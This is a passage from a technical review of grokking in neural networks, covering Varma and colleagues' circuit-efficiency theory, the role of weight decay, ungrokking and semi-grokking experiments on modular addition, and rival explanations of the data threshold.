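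The argument does not specify how quickly memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows, so we cannot use it to predict the critical size. It also does not guarantee that the critical size is smaller than the full set of possible inputs. Varma and colleagues note that when a task has few possible inputs, memorisation may remain more efficient than generalisation even if the network trains on all of them.

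### A model with two circuits

Varma and colleagues model the competition with two predefined circuits, one that generalises and one that memorises. On each training example, both give a logit of 1 to the right answer and 0 to all others. Training can only scale the circuits, by weights w_G for the generalising one and w_M for the memorising one, so the right answer gets a total logit of w_G + w_M. On a held-out example, the generalising circuit still adds w_G to the right answer, but the memorising circuit adds w_M to a wrong one. The model answers held-out examples correctly when w_G is larger than w_M.

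Let P_G and P_M be the norms of the two circuits at a weight of 1, so that the more efficient circuit has the smaller P. Scaling a circuit to weight w gives it a norm of w^(1/κ) × P. This form comes from networks with ReLU activations and no biases: if such a network has κ layers, multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its outputs by c^κ. The squared norms add up to

cost = w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²

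We can find the cheapest mixture by holding the total logit constant, which also keeps the prediction loss constant, and moving a little weight from one circuit to the other. For κ below 2, the cost is lowest where such a move makes no difference to first order, which means that the two derivatives are equal:

w_G^(2/κ − 1) P_G² = w_M^(2/κ − 1) P_M²

Rearranging gives the ratio of the weights:

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2/(2/κ − 1))

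Varma and colleagues use κ = 1.2 in their simulations, which makes the exponent 3. The table sets P_G = 1 and increases the parameter norm that memorisation requires, which should rise as the dataset grows.

| P_M | w_G / w_M | Generalising share of the logit | Answer on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/8 | 11% | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | tie |
| 2 | 8 | 89% | right |

The general theorem covers any number of circuits and other norm penalties. Each circuit's weight is proportional to P^(−qκ/(q − κ)), where q = 2 corresponds to ordinary weight decay. With q = 2 and κ = 1.2, the exponent is −3, as in the derivation above.

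The weight decay strength, α, does not appear in the ratio because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally. It only changes the size of the total logit. With 113 possible answers, P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, raising α from 0.005 to 0.05 lowers the best total logit from about 8.8 to 6.6, but the generalising circuit contributes eight ninths of it in both cases. The critical dataset size is the size at which P_M equals P_G, so it should not depend on α either, as long as α is above zero.

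The strength of weight decay may still affect how long a network takes to generalise. Nanda and colleagues' network for p = 53 grokked only after they raised weight decay from 1 to 5. This does not contradict the theory, since the network might have generalised under the weaker setting with much more training.

When κ is 2 or more, by contrast, no mixture has a lower weight-decay penalty than the more efficient circuit alone, so that circuit takes all the weight. When κ is above 2, there is also a barrier between the two solutions. For example, with κ = 3, P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and a total logit of 1, the penalty is 4 for the memorising circuit alone and 1 for the generalising circuit alone, but moving the first 1% of the weight from the memorising to the generalising circuit raises the penalty from 4 to 4.02. Gradient descent could therefore get stuck with the memorising circuit even though the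 generalising circuit has a much lower penalty.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a barrier of this kind in linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. The penalty on each learned feature has the same form as the cost above, with the number of layers in place of κ, so the barrier appears in networks with three or more layers. When they started a three-layer network with one of two features already learned, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other, compared with about 10 from a random start.

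The analogy to modular addition is incomplete for two reasons. These linear networks cannot memorise their noisy training data, and they cross the barrier because of random variation between small training batches. Varma and colleagues use the whole training set at every step, so their training has no such variation.

Nobody knows which value of κ would suit a real transformer. No whole number of layers gives 1.2, and counting layers would usually give 3 or more, in which case one circuit should take over completely. Varma and colleagues leave open whether to expect this or a mixture of the two circuits, though the semi-grokking they later found fits a mixture better. The assumed power law between norm and logits does not seem to fit their measurements of trained networks. The derivation also requires two circuits that share no parameters and produce identical logits on the training set,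 but the trigonometric circuit gives substantial logits to wrong answers too. Varma and colleagues present the model as a check that their three conditions are enough to produce grokking, and do not claim that it makes quantitative predictions about real networks.

### Why the generalising circuit has to come later

To control how fast each circuit learns, Varma and colleagues write its weight as a product of two numbers and train both by gradient descent. The gradient for one number is proportional to the other, so a circuit grows slowly if one of its numbers starts small. They start one number at 0 for both circuits and vary the other's starting value.

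| P_G, P_M | Starting values (generalising, memorising) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | grokking, with the generalising weight growing noticeably only by step 2,500 |
| 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | test loss stays high |
| 1, 2 | 1, 1 | test loss falls together with training loss |

In the simulation, removing either the efficiency advantage or the difference in learning speed eliminates the delayed generalisation. Varma and colleagues set the speed difference by hand, so the simulation does not explain why real networks learn the generalising circuit slowly, which they list as an open question.

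For evidence from real networks, they relied on Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, in which the trigonometric circuit kept developing long after training accuracy reached 100%. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, have since tested the condition by measuring the two speeds in separate runs. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the modular division table, for ten primes between 97 and 139, with ten seeds each. They measured generalisation time as the number of epochs to 99% accuracy on held-out pairs. For memorisation time, they replaced the answers with random labels, so that the network could only memorise, and counted the epochs to 99% training accuracy.

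In small networks, generalisation was faster than memorisation, and there was no grokking. As network size increased, both became faster, but memorisation sped up more and overtook generalisation. The network size at which this happened had a rank correlation of 0.988, across the ten primes, with the size at which all ten seeds began to grok.

Capacity alone does not explain the result. Song and Ye estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Random labels for half the division table at p = 113 take up about 43,000 bits, so by that estimate a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. Yet networks well above that size, which had room to memorise the training set, still learned the rule first and generalised without a delay.

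The number of examples seems to affect both the circuit a network ends up with, which Varma and colleagues' theory addresses, and the delay, which Song and Ye studied experimentally. Song and Ye found that memorisation time grows exponentially with the share of a network's capacity that the labels take up. In their fit, the time triples with each further tenth of the capacity. A large enough training set should therefore slow memorisation so much that grokking disappears and networks generalise at once, as Nanda and colleagues saw with 60% or more of the table at p = 113.

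Song and Ye extrapolated their formulas and predicted that, with half the table, no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They then found five exceptions at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

The high correlation is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because grokking is defined here as a gap between the epochs at which training and held-out accuracy become high. The generalisation time is therefore nearly one half of the quantity being predicted. The comparison does show that the time a network needs to fit random labels is a good but imperfect stand-in for the time it needs to fit the real answers. Consistent grokking began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing point, and networks between these two sizes fitted the real answers sooner than they would have fitted random ones. They may have been using regularities in the answers,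 or a partly formed generalising circuit may have helped.

### Measuring the efficiency of each circuit

To measure efficiency in their own test, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the two circuits. For memorisation, they trained on completely random labels and assumed that the whole parameter norm served to memorise them. For generalisation, they trained on large shares of the real table and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the logit vector's length lay in the trigonometric directions. They repeated this with different seeds, dataset sizes and weight decay strengths, and recorded each run's parameter norm and average logit for the correct answer.

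They then sorted the runs into six groups by logit and plotted the norm against the dataset size within each group. For the same logit, memorising networks need more norm on larger datasets, while the norm of generalising networks stays flat. Both results match the predictions.

The 95% criterion seems strict enough for its purpose. In the idealised case from earlier, a pure lookup table has a share roughly equal to the square root of the training fraction, or about 55% when it covers 30% of the pairs. It would meet the criterion only if it covered more than about 91% of the pairs.

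However, the networks vary a great deal between seeds, and in the plot for generalising networks, logits do not seem to increase with norm. Varma and colleagues explain this as a statistical artefact of the differences between seeds, since larger norms do produce larger logits among runs with the same seed and dataset size but different weight decay. They suspect that each seed leads to a different version of the circuit, for example one with different key frequencies, and that some versions are more efficient than others.

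Memorising networks vary even more, and the most efficient of them are more efficient than some generalising networks. The critical dataset size therefore differs from run to run, and Varma and colleagues call it an oversimplified concept. The model above suggests that even small variations could matter, since with an exponent of 3, a 10% change in the ratio of the two norms changes the ratio of the weights by a third.

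The trends support the theory more firmly than any particular crossing point would, partly because random labels make memorisation harder than it needs to be. They remove regularities that a circuit could use to memorise real sums. For example, a circuit could store a + b and b + a together because they have the same answer. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) kept this shortcut available by giving both orders of a pair the same random label. The shortcut would save little near the critical size, since with 12% of the table in training only about 6% of the examples are redundant in this way. But all pairs with the same total also have the same answer, and a circuit might use this for some totals or some groups of numbers without computing the full rule. If real sums are easier to memorise than random labels, the true critical size is larger than these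 curves suggest.

The flat curves for generalisation have a different weakness. Varma and colleagues measured them on large datasets, because only those produced networks that purely generalise. Networks near the critical size may contain both circuits, so we have to assume that the parameter norm needed to generalise stays the same there. Comparing the two sets of curves is also less reliable because circuits are measured only by the correct answer's logit, and the trigonometric circuit may need a larger logit than a memorising circuit to reach the same loss.

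### Grokking without weight decay

The theory relies on weight decay to move norm from one circuit to the other, and there is plenty of evidence that weight decay affects how fast networks generalise. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicts that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to weight decay, so doubling the decay should halve the time. In Kataria's sweep of MLPs, doubling the decay cut the time by about 36%, and weight decay had a higher rank correlation with the timing than any other setting. Nanda and colleagues also found that their transformers took significantly longer to grok with less weight decay.

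But some networks generalise without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes a two-layer MLP that grokked on modular arithmetic while its parameter norm increased, and offers it as a counterexample to Varma and colleagues' account. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), networks without weight decay also eventually generalised perfectly, but their test accuracy no longer rose sharply. Singh and colleagues later saw norms grow in networks trained on another network's outputs.

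*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) adds the example of a two-layer MLP that generalised when trained without weight decay on 80% of the addition table. This is weaker evidence about grokking, because networks trained on that much data often generalise without delay.

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, but they think it makes the theory incomplete, not wrong. They suggest that some other effect also favours the generalising circuit, such as the tendency of gradient descent to find certain solutions, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. This would explain why grokking becomes slower with less weight decay but does not always disappear. This suggestion is hard to test because they do not say how strong the other effect is or measure it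 separately.

A rising norm does not by itself contradict the theory, because efficiency depends on the norm a circuit needs to produce a given logit. In the two-circuit model with κ = 1.2, a memorising circuit with P_M = 2 and a logit of 5 has a norm of about 7.6. A generalising circuit with P_G = 1 and a logit of 15 has a norm of about 9.6. A network that switched from the first to the second would be using a circuit twice as efficient, even though its total norm had risen. Testing whether a network without weight decay contradicts the theory would require comparing norms at equal logits.

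The 2023 counterexample is harder to explain this way because that network used a squared-error loss. This loss sets a target for each output, so the outputs could not keep growing as logits do under the usual loss. The increase in norm during the transition would count against the theory if the network had nearly reached those targets before it generalised, but not if its outputs were still growing.

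### What weight decay may be doing instead

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain why removing weight decay often prevents grokking. Soon after a network has fitted its training examples, the gradient points mostly in the direction that scales up the logits. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the parameter updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that they coincide. Scaling the logits leaves the network's answers unchanged, so it doesn't improve generalisation.

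Without weight decay, the logits eventually grow too large for the computer to calculate the loss accurately. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so when the right answer's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 16, their exponentials are too small to change the sum, and the computed loss is exactly zero. The part of the gradient that would strengthen the right answer is then also zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities.

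They trained MLPs without weight decay on different shares of the p = 113 addition table and counted the examples affected by collapse. Generalisation stopped when collapse began. Collapse began earlier with smaller training sets, which are easier to fit, and with 40% of the table it began before test accuracy had improved at all. With 64-bit arithmetic, the logits can differ by about 36 before collapse occurs, so it began later and the networks generalised more.

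They also tested the explanation by replacing the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, which prevents collapse. An MLP with two hidden layers then grokked on 40% of the table without weight decay, and its norm increased substantially. When they set the gradients for the correct answers to zero, generalisation stopped much as it does in a collapse. These experiments are good evidence that rounding errors, rather than the lack of pressure towards a small norm, prevented these networks from grokking.

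Prieto and colleagues conclude that the main roles of weight decay are to prevent such errors and to stop the network from merely scaling its logits. Their experiments show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm, but not that efficiency is irrelevant. One of their results fits the theory rather well. They built an optimiser that removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a long period of overfitting. With small steps, such an optimiser keeps the norm nearly constant, so the network can lower its loss only by becoming more efficient, that is, by getting better logits from the same norm.

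In the two-circuit model, maximising the total logit at a fixed norm gives the same ratio of weights as minimising the norm at a fixed total logit. The theory therefore needs some limit on norm growth, and weight decay is one way to provide it.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested directly whether the norm is constant. They first trained two-layer MLPs on modular addition in the ordinary way and recorded the weight norm at which each one grokked. For p = 59, this norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the data used for training rose from 30% to 65%. This fits the claim that the norm needed to generalise does not depend on the size of the dataset, although the measured norm also includes whatever remained of the memorising circuit.

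They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level between 15% below and 15% above the recorded value. The networks grokked at every level, so they did not need to reduce the norm or pass through a particular value. Grokking took longer at higher norms, and each increase of 10% of the recorded value roughly doubled the time. Rescaling the weights only once changed the time by no more than about 15%. The effect also depends on the architecture, because layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales a network's internal signals, weakens the link between the size of the weights and the size of the logits.

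In an earlier paper with several of the same authors, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about norms. They derive a delay that is inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, and proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms before and after grokking. In 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay and learning rate as predicted. They also argue that there can be no delay unless the memorising solution has the larger norm, but their proof covers only training with regularisation, so it does not conflict with the networks that grok without regularisation.

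The law does not by itself explain why smaller datasets lengthen the delay. Varma and colleagues measured that memorising fewer examples takes less norm, so a smaller dataset should reduce the ratio and shorten the delay, but in experiments the delay becomes far longer. Near the critical size the predicted delay would approach zero, whereas the transformer that learned from 12% of the table needed about 18 million epochs. Most of that wait must come from something other than the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights.

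Networks seem to need weight decay even less once they have generalised. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing weight decay after grokking on the Dyck task, which involves matching brackets, lowered accuracy by only 0.009. The paper concludes that weight decay compresses the solution but does not drive generalisation. But the experiment began with networks that already generalised, so it cannot show how they came to do so. Varma and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect a network to return to memorising just because weight decay is removed.

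*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), however, argues that weight decay acts as a threshold for forming the trigonometric structure in two-layer networks. If so, the strength of weight decay could determine whether some networks generalise at all, as well as how fast.

The dispute also affects the prediction that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay. That prediction holds if weight decay is the only influence on which circuit the network uses, or if every other influence favours the same circuit as weight decay does. If gradient descent has its own bias, based on a different measure, stronger weight decay would shift the balance between the two and could change the critical size.

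## Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the number of training examples decides which circuit is more efficient, removing examples should be able to undo generalisation. Suppose a network has learned the whole addition table with the generalising circuit, and training then continues on a small random subset. The network already answers every example in the subset correctly. But if the subset is smaller than the critical dataset size, a memorising circuit could produce the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. Weight decay should then shift the network towards the memorising circuit, and its accuracy on all the other pairs should fall. Varma and colleagues called this reversal ungrokking and predicted it before they observed it.

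The theory also predicts that, as the subset shrinks, final test accuracy should fall sharply near the critical size. The curve of accuracy against subset size should be the same for every strength of weight decay because, in the theory, stronger decay shrinks both circuits and leaves the balance between them unchanged. This second prediction is less obvious, since we might expect stronger decay to erase more of what a network has learned.

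### The ungrokking experiment

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs of the p = 113 table, then continued training on a random subset with a range of weight decay strengths. They measured test accuracy once training had converged. One set of runs used seven subset sizes, each about 25% larger than the last, from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the table), with ten seeds per size.

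Test accuracy started at 100% in every run. It fell almost to zero on the smallest subsets, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy remained high on the larger subsets and settled in between on intermediate ones, for example at about 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs. The curves for different weight decays overlapped almost perfectly, as predicted.

The fall is steep but continuous. When Varma and colleagues grouped the converged networks by parameter norm, test accuracy rose smoothly with subset size within each group. The ratio of the trigonometric logit to the memorising logit also rose steadily, by six orders of magnitude in total. That figure is probably unreliable, because the method for separating the two logits counts some memorisation as part of the trigonometric logit. When little memorisation is left, the ratio's denominator is very small and uncertain.

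Starting from the full table leaves no pairs held out, so a test accuracy of 100% at that stage does not show that the network generalises. Nor does the check that more than 95% of the logit vector's length is trigonometric, because a pure lookup table covering every pair would also pass it. The second stage of training provides better evidence. On the largest subset, networks were no longer trained on about 11,300 pairs, yet they still answered most of them correctly after long training with weight decay. A lookup table should have lost those entries, since keeping them would increase the weight norm without lowering the loss.

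The experiment also covered nine other tasks, some in modular arithmetic and some involving combining permutations. Test accuracy dropped below 100% in many cases, often to nearly zero. For most tasks, the subset size at which it dropped did not depend on the weight decay.

The exceptions are hard to interpret because these networks trained for a fixed 100,000 steps after the switch to a smaller training set. Weaker decay should move a network towards the memorising circuit more slowly, so the curves could differ at that point and still meet later. The critical size may also depend on weight decay in some tasks, which could happen if gradient descent itself favours one of the circuits. Longer runs on those tasks would help to decide between these explanations. It would also be useful to continue training on a small subset without weight decay, since the network should keep generalising if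 weight decay is the only cause of ungrokking.

### Other ways to lose a learned rule

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on something new, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If a network that can add starts training on subtraction, it gets the new examples wrong, and the updates that correct these errors can overwrite the weights it used for addition. Varma and colleagues regard ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting, although it needs no new examples and no errors on the old ones. Their theory predicts a threshold in the number of remaining examples and a final accuracy that does not depend on weight decay. A general tendency to forget gives no reason to expect either result.

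Networks can also lose test accuracy when their training data stay the same. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained an MLP without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy remained perfect. This is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, though they describe it as a collapse to chance. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell slightly after its peak and then held steady for a long time.

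Prakash and Martin saw a similar decline in a one-layer transformer trained on addition mod 113. Its average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, again far above chance. The circuit-efficiency theory predicts that a network with weight decay and plenty of data will keep generalising, but it makes no such prediction without weight decay. Prakash and Martin do not include weight decay in their list of the transformer's settings, so it is unclear whether their result conflicts with the theory.

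Prakash and Martin's measurements suggest that the transformer's generalising circuit was damaged but still partly working after the collapse. The same three frequencies dominated the logits before and after, but their share of the energy in the embedding fell from 89% to 12%, with the rest spread over many other frequencies. Prakash and Martin attribute the loss of accuracy to a few weights that had grown abnormally large. In ungrokking, by contrast, a memorising circuit should replace the generalising one because the memorising circuit needs less norm.

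*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) describes a language model with 11.5 million parameters that learned a rule and then lost it, also without any removal of data. The model was trained on web text, and the rule was to continue sentences about girls with "she". After 925 steps, it preferred "she" to "he" in 94% of test prompts such as "Sue cried because". By step 3,500 it almost never did, although it still chose "he" correctly after boys' names. The web text contained few examples that supported the rule, and the model's general preference for "he" had overridden it. When the same kind of model was trained on simple stories with far more supporting examples, the rule survived in all nine runs.

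Li and Sreedhar also edited the training texts. Changing all the supporting examples in the stories into counterexamples destroyed the rule in all three runs. Adding supporting examples to the web text did not restore the rule, even at up to three times their density in the stories. Li and Sreedhar present the effect as related to ungrokking, but it does not test the same theory, because the rule competed with a common pattern in the text, not with a circuit that had memorised individual examples.

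| Effect | Change in the training data | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | new examples, usually from another task | updates for the new examples overwrite older weights |
| Ungrokking | examples removed, none added | weight decay favours memorising when few examples remain |
| Anti-grokking | none | a few weights grow abnormally large |
| Natural ungrokking | none | a more common pattern overrides a rarely supported rule |

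### Semi-grokking near the critical size

Under the two-circuit model, a network trained on a dataset of the critical size could end up with either a single circuit or a mixture of both. With a mixture, test accuracy should improve late in training but stop at a middling level, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. The theory does not predict which outcome will occur, so finding semi-grokking supports it less strongly than finding ungrokking does.

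The model needs a small change to produce intermediate accuracy. The original version gets the held-out pairs either all right or all wrong, because the memorising circuit gives the same wrong logit, w_M, on each of them. In a real network, the wrong logits should vary between pairs. This illustration assumes that they are normally distributed with mean w_M and a standard deviation of an arbitrarily chosen 10% of that mean. The accuracy on held-out pairs is then the share of pairs whose wrong logit is below w_G. With κ = 1.2, as before, the results are as follows.

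| P_M / P_G | w_G / w_M | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 31% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.02 | 1.05 | 69% |
| 1.06 | 1.20 | 98% |

A change of about 14% in the relative norms is enough to take accuracy from near zero to near perfect. If circuit efficiency varies between seeds by more than that, most networks will end up near one extreme or the other, and few will show semi-grokking.

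Varma and colleagues expected this difficulty because they had found that accuracy changes sharply with the ratio of the two circuits. They also knew that training takes extremely long at small fractions of the table. So they chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the critical size and relied on variation between seeds, hoping that in some runs an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising circuit would leave the two balanced. They trained 200 networks from random initialisations, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs.

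At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking. In one of them, test accuracy spiked several times before it settled at 83%, while training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. The causes of the spikes and the fluctuations are unknown. Many other runs generalised fully after staying at middling accuracy for millions of epochs or passing through several plateaus.

These temporary plateaus make it uncertain whether the six runs had finished. Varma and colleagues guess that with more training, many of the semi-grokking runs would generalise fully, and many runs that had not generalised at all would do so at least partly. The experiment shows that a network can stay at middling accuracy for a very long time, but it gives weaker evidence that training ends in a balanced mixture.

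### The run with 1,532 pairs

One of these runs, which Varma and colleagues picked by hand for closer study, trained on 1,532 pairs, or 12% of the table.

| Epoch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 million | test accuracy rose to about 55% |
| 8–18 million | test accuracy stayed near 55% |
| 18 million | parameter norm dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100% |
| 32 million | test loss rose, for unknown reasons |

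A commutative memorising circuit cannot explain the plateau at 55%. With 12% of the table in training, only about 12% of held-out pairs have a mirror image there, so such a circuit would get about 13% of held-out pairs right, including lucky guesses. The network must have been computing a good part of the rule or using some regularity that covers far more pairs than mirror images do.

Varma and colleagues attribute the plateau to a balance between a memorising circuit and a fairly inefficient generalising one. They suspect that gradient descent then found a more efficient generalising circuit, which took longer to learn. The drop in parameter norm fits this, because a more efficient circuit can produce the same logits with smaller weights. But it does not show that the circuit was new, since the norm would also fall if the existing generalising circuit gradually improved until it could displace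 the memorising one. Comparing the key frequencies before and after epoch 18 million would help distinguish these explanations, because a new circuit might use different frequencies.

Test loss depends on how confident the network is as well as on whether its answers are correct, so it can rise while every answer remains correct. The late rise in test loss therefore does not necessarily mean that anti-grokking has begun.

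Had training stopped at 15 million epochs, this run would have counted as a case of semi-grokking.

### Why the starting network matters

The theory concerns the circuit a network should end up with, so its starting point should not matter if training lasts long enough. In these experiments, it made a large difference. A randomly initialised network reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 training pairs, while networks that had already learned the full table ended at about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs.

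This comparison is rough. The 2,000 figure comes from a single run, and the run with 1,532 pairs reached 100%, so networks that start from random weights do not generally need 2,000 pairs. Grokked networks were trained on at most 1,494 pairs and randomly initialised networks on at least 1,500, so the two kinds were never compared at the same subset size. Near 1,500 pairs, grokked networks kept high accuracy, while some randomly initialised networks had not generalised at all.

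One possible explanation is that the grokked networks kept using the generalising circuit below the critical size simply because they already had it. Varma and colleagues tested this by comparing training losses at convergence. In every case, the network that started from a grokked solution had a lower loss than the one that started from random weights. They do not say whether this loss includes the weight-decay penalty, which matters because a network can lower its prediction loss by using larger weights. If it does, the grokked networks had found better solutions than the randomly initialised ones, by the measure that training minimises.

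One of at least three possible reasons the random starts fell short is that they needed more time. If so, with enough training they would reach the same accuracy as the grokked networks on the same number of pairs.

Alternatively, a network that trains on every pair in the table may find a more efficient version of the generalising circuit than one that trains on 12% of them, and keep it when its training set shrinks. To check this, one could let networks grok on, say, 30% of the table before reducing their data. If they lose accuracy at larger subset sizes than networks that first learned the full table, the efficiency of the first circuit matters.

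The remaining possibility is that a barrier separates the two solutions, like those Ersoy and Wiesner studied in linear networks. The result would then depend on where training starts, which physicists call hysteresis. When Ersoy and Wiesner started a network in a trapped state, with neither of its two features learned, it took more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first and more than 10,000 to learn both. A barrier would explain why memorising networks keep memorising at sizes where grokked networks keep generalising.

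Ersoy and Wiesner found that the logarithm of the escape time grows in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. The experiments on modular addition use all the training pairs at every step, so a barrier should be especially hard to cross in them. Yet many of the runs from random starts generalised after millions of epochs, which suggests they either faced no barrier or had another way past it. The analogy is also limited because Ersoy and Wiesner trapped their networks by changing the regularisation strength, not by removing examples.

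In physics, hysteresis is typical of first-order phase transitions, in which a system jumps between two distinct states. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition they found is first-order, so research on phase transitions does not yet settle the question.

The gap between the two kinds of start is partly why Varma and colleagues call the idea of a critical dataset size oversimplified. Initialisation and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds, and therefore the dataset size at which it ends up with middling accuracy.

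The threshold of 800 to 1,000 pairs for grokked networks is probably the closest measured so far to the critical size as the theory defines it, because these networks reached the lowest losses. It could still be too low for a typical network if training on the full table produces unusually efficient circuits.

### Experiments by other groups

No one seems to have published an independent replication of ungrokking or semi-grokking in modular addition. Several groups have trained new networks on different amounts of data, which tests a related but different claim.

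*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* varies network width in almost the same setup as Varma and colleagues. Wider networks reached near-perfect validation accuracy with fewer training pairs, which the paper interprets as a smaller critical size. But all the networks started from random weights, so the wider ones may have learned the generalising circuit sooner. Continuing to train grokked networks of different widths on less data would distinguish between these explanations.

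*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also reports a threshold in modular addition. Networks memorised their training pairs within 500 steps at every dataset size, but generalised only above the threshold, where the time to generalise dropped from 3,500 steps to 500 as the dataset grew. This agrees with earlier results on how data affect the delay. Neither these experiments nor those by Singh and colleagues, who looked for grokking at several fractions of the table, show what would happen to a network that generalised and then lost most of its training examples.

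Ungrokking should take fairly little compute to replicate, since test accuracy often collapsed within 100,000 steps on the nine additional tasks. Semi-grokking takes much more compute to study, because only about 3% of the runs showed it clearly and a plateau can last for ten million epochs.

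## Other explanations of the data threshold

According to the circuit efficiency explanation, the threshold exists because, with too few examples, computing the rule takes more weight norm than storing the answers. Other researchers have looked at what the examples determine, how fast each solution forms, how many examples a proof requires, and how much of the space of possible weights each solution occupies. Some of these explanations concern the smallest training set from which a network can generalise at all, while others concern the size at which the delay before generalisation disappears.

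### Enough examples to place the numbers on a line

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni et al., 2022) argues that a network generalises when its training pairs determine how it must represent the numbers. The theory covers ordinary addition, without remainders. A small model turns each number k into a trainable embedding Eₖ, adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the sum, so i + j and j + i count as one example, which gives 55 examples for the numbers 0 to 9.

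Suppose the training set contains both 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, and the model gets both right. The decoder then outputs 3 for E₀ + E₃ and also for E₁ + E₂. If it never gives the same answer to two different inputs, the inputs must be equal:

E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂

It follows that E₃ − E₂ = E₁ − E₀, so the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 0 to 1. Training on 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 likewise makes the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 0 to 1. If E₀ is 5 and E₁ is 7, for example, E₂ must be 9 and E₃ must be 11. The held-out pair 1 + 3 then gives 7 + 11 = 18, the same as 2 + 2, so a model trained on 2 + 2 also gets 1 + 3 right.

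Enough such equations force all ten numbers to lie on a line at equal spacing. Only the starting point and step size remain free, so ten unknown positions require eight independent equations. A group of n training pairs with the same answer gives n − 1 equations, so we can estimate how many a random training set provides.

| Training pairs | Share of the 55 | Different answers covered, on average | Equations, on average |
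|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20% | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| 22 | 40% | 13.7 | 8.3 |
| 33 | 60% | 16.4 | 16.6 |

The count reaches eight at about 40% of the examples. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a random training set fixing a unique line also rises sharply at a critical fraction of about 0.4. In the networks they trained, the number of steps needed to form the line changed abruptly near this fraction too.

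The critical fraction applies to random training sets, and a well-chosen set can be much smaller. The five pairs that add up to 8 and the five that add up to 9 provide eight independent equations, so these ten examples, 18% of all pairs, are enough to fix the line. A model trained on only those ten would still get most sums wrong, because its decoder would have seen only two answers. To generalise in this way, a model needs enough equations to fix the line and at least one example of every answer.

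The theory also explains why generalisation takes longer with less data. Liu and colleagues replace the real training loss with a simpler one, the average squared error in the equations, scaled by the size of the embeddings. Under gradient descent, the error in the numbers' positions then splits into independent components that each decay exponentially at their own rate, and the slowest rate sets the time to generalise. Below the critical fraction, at least one of these rates is usually zero, because no equation corrects that component. Above it, the slowest rate increases on average with the amount of data. Generalisation times in trained networks followed the predicted trend but did not match the predicted values. Circuit efficiency does not explain the delay in comparable detail.

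### How far the line argument reaches

Liu and colleagues note that their critical fraction agrees with the experiments of Power and colleagues, but those experiments used a much larger table. The number of equations needed grows in proportion to p, while the number of pairs grows with p², so the fraction needed falls as p grows. By the same count, ordinary addition with p = 97 reaches the required 95 equations at about 4.5% of the pairs. The true threshold would be somewhat higher, since some equations repeat information and some numbers may not appear in any equation. Even so, the agreement at 40% looks like a coincidence.

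Modular addition poses a more basic problem, because the equations can all hold exactly only if every number has the same embedding. For p = 7, they require equal spacing, and 6 + 1 = 0 + 0 then requires seven equal steps to sum to zero. Real networks avoid this by placing the numbers on a circle. On a circle of radius 1, E₀ + E₃ and E₁ + E₂ point in the same direction but have lengths of 0.45 and 1.80, and the decoder has to give the same answer for both. Liu and colleagues recognise that such decoders call for a different measure of distance. They also trained a transformer on addition mod 53, and its embeddings formed a circle as it generalised. This supports the link between structure and generalisation but does not test the threshold.

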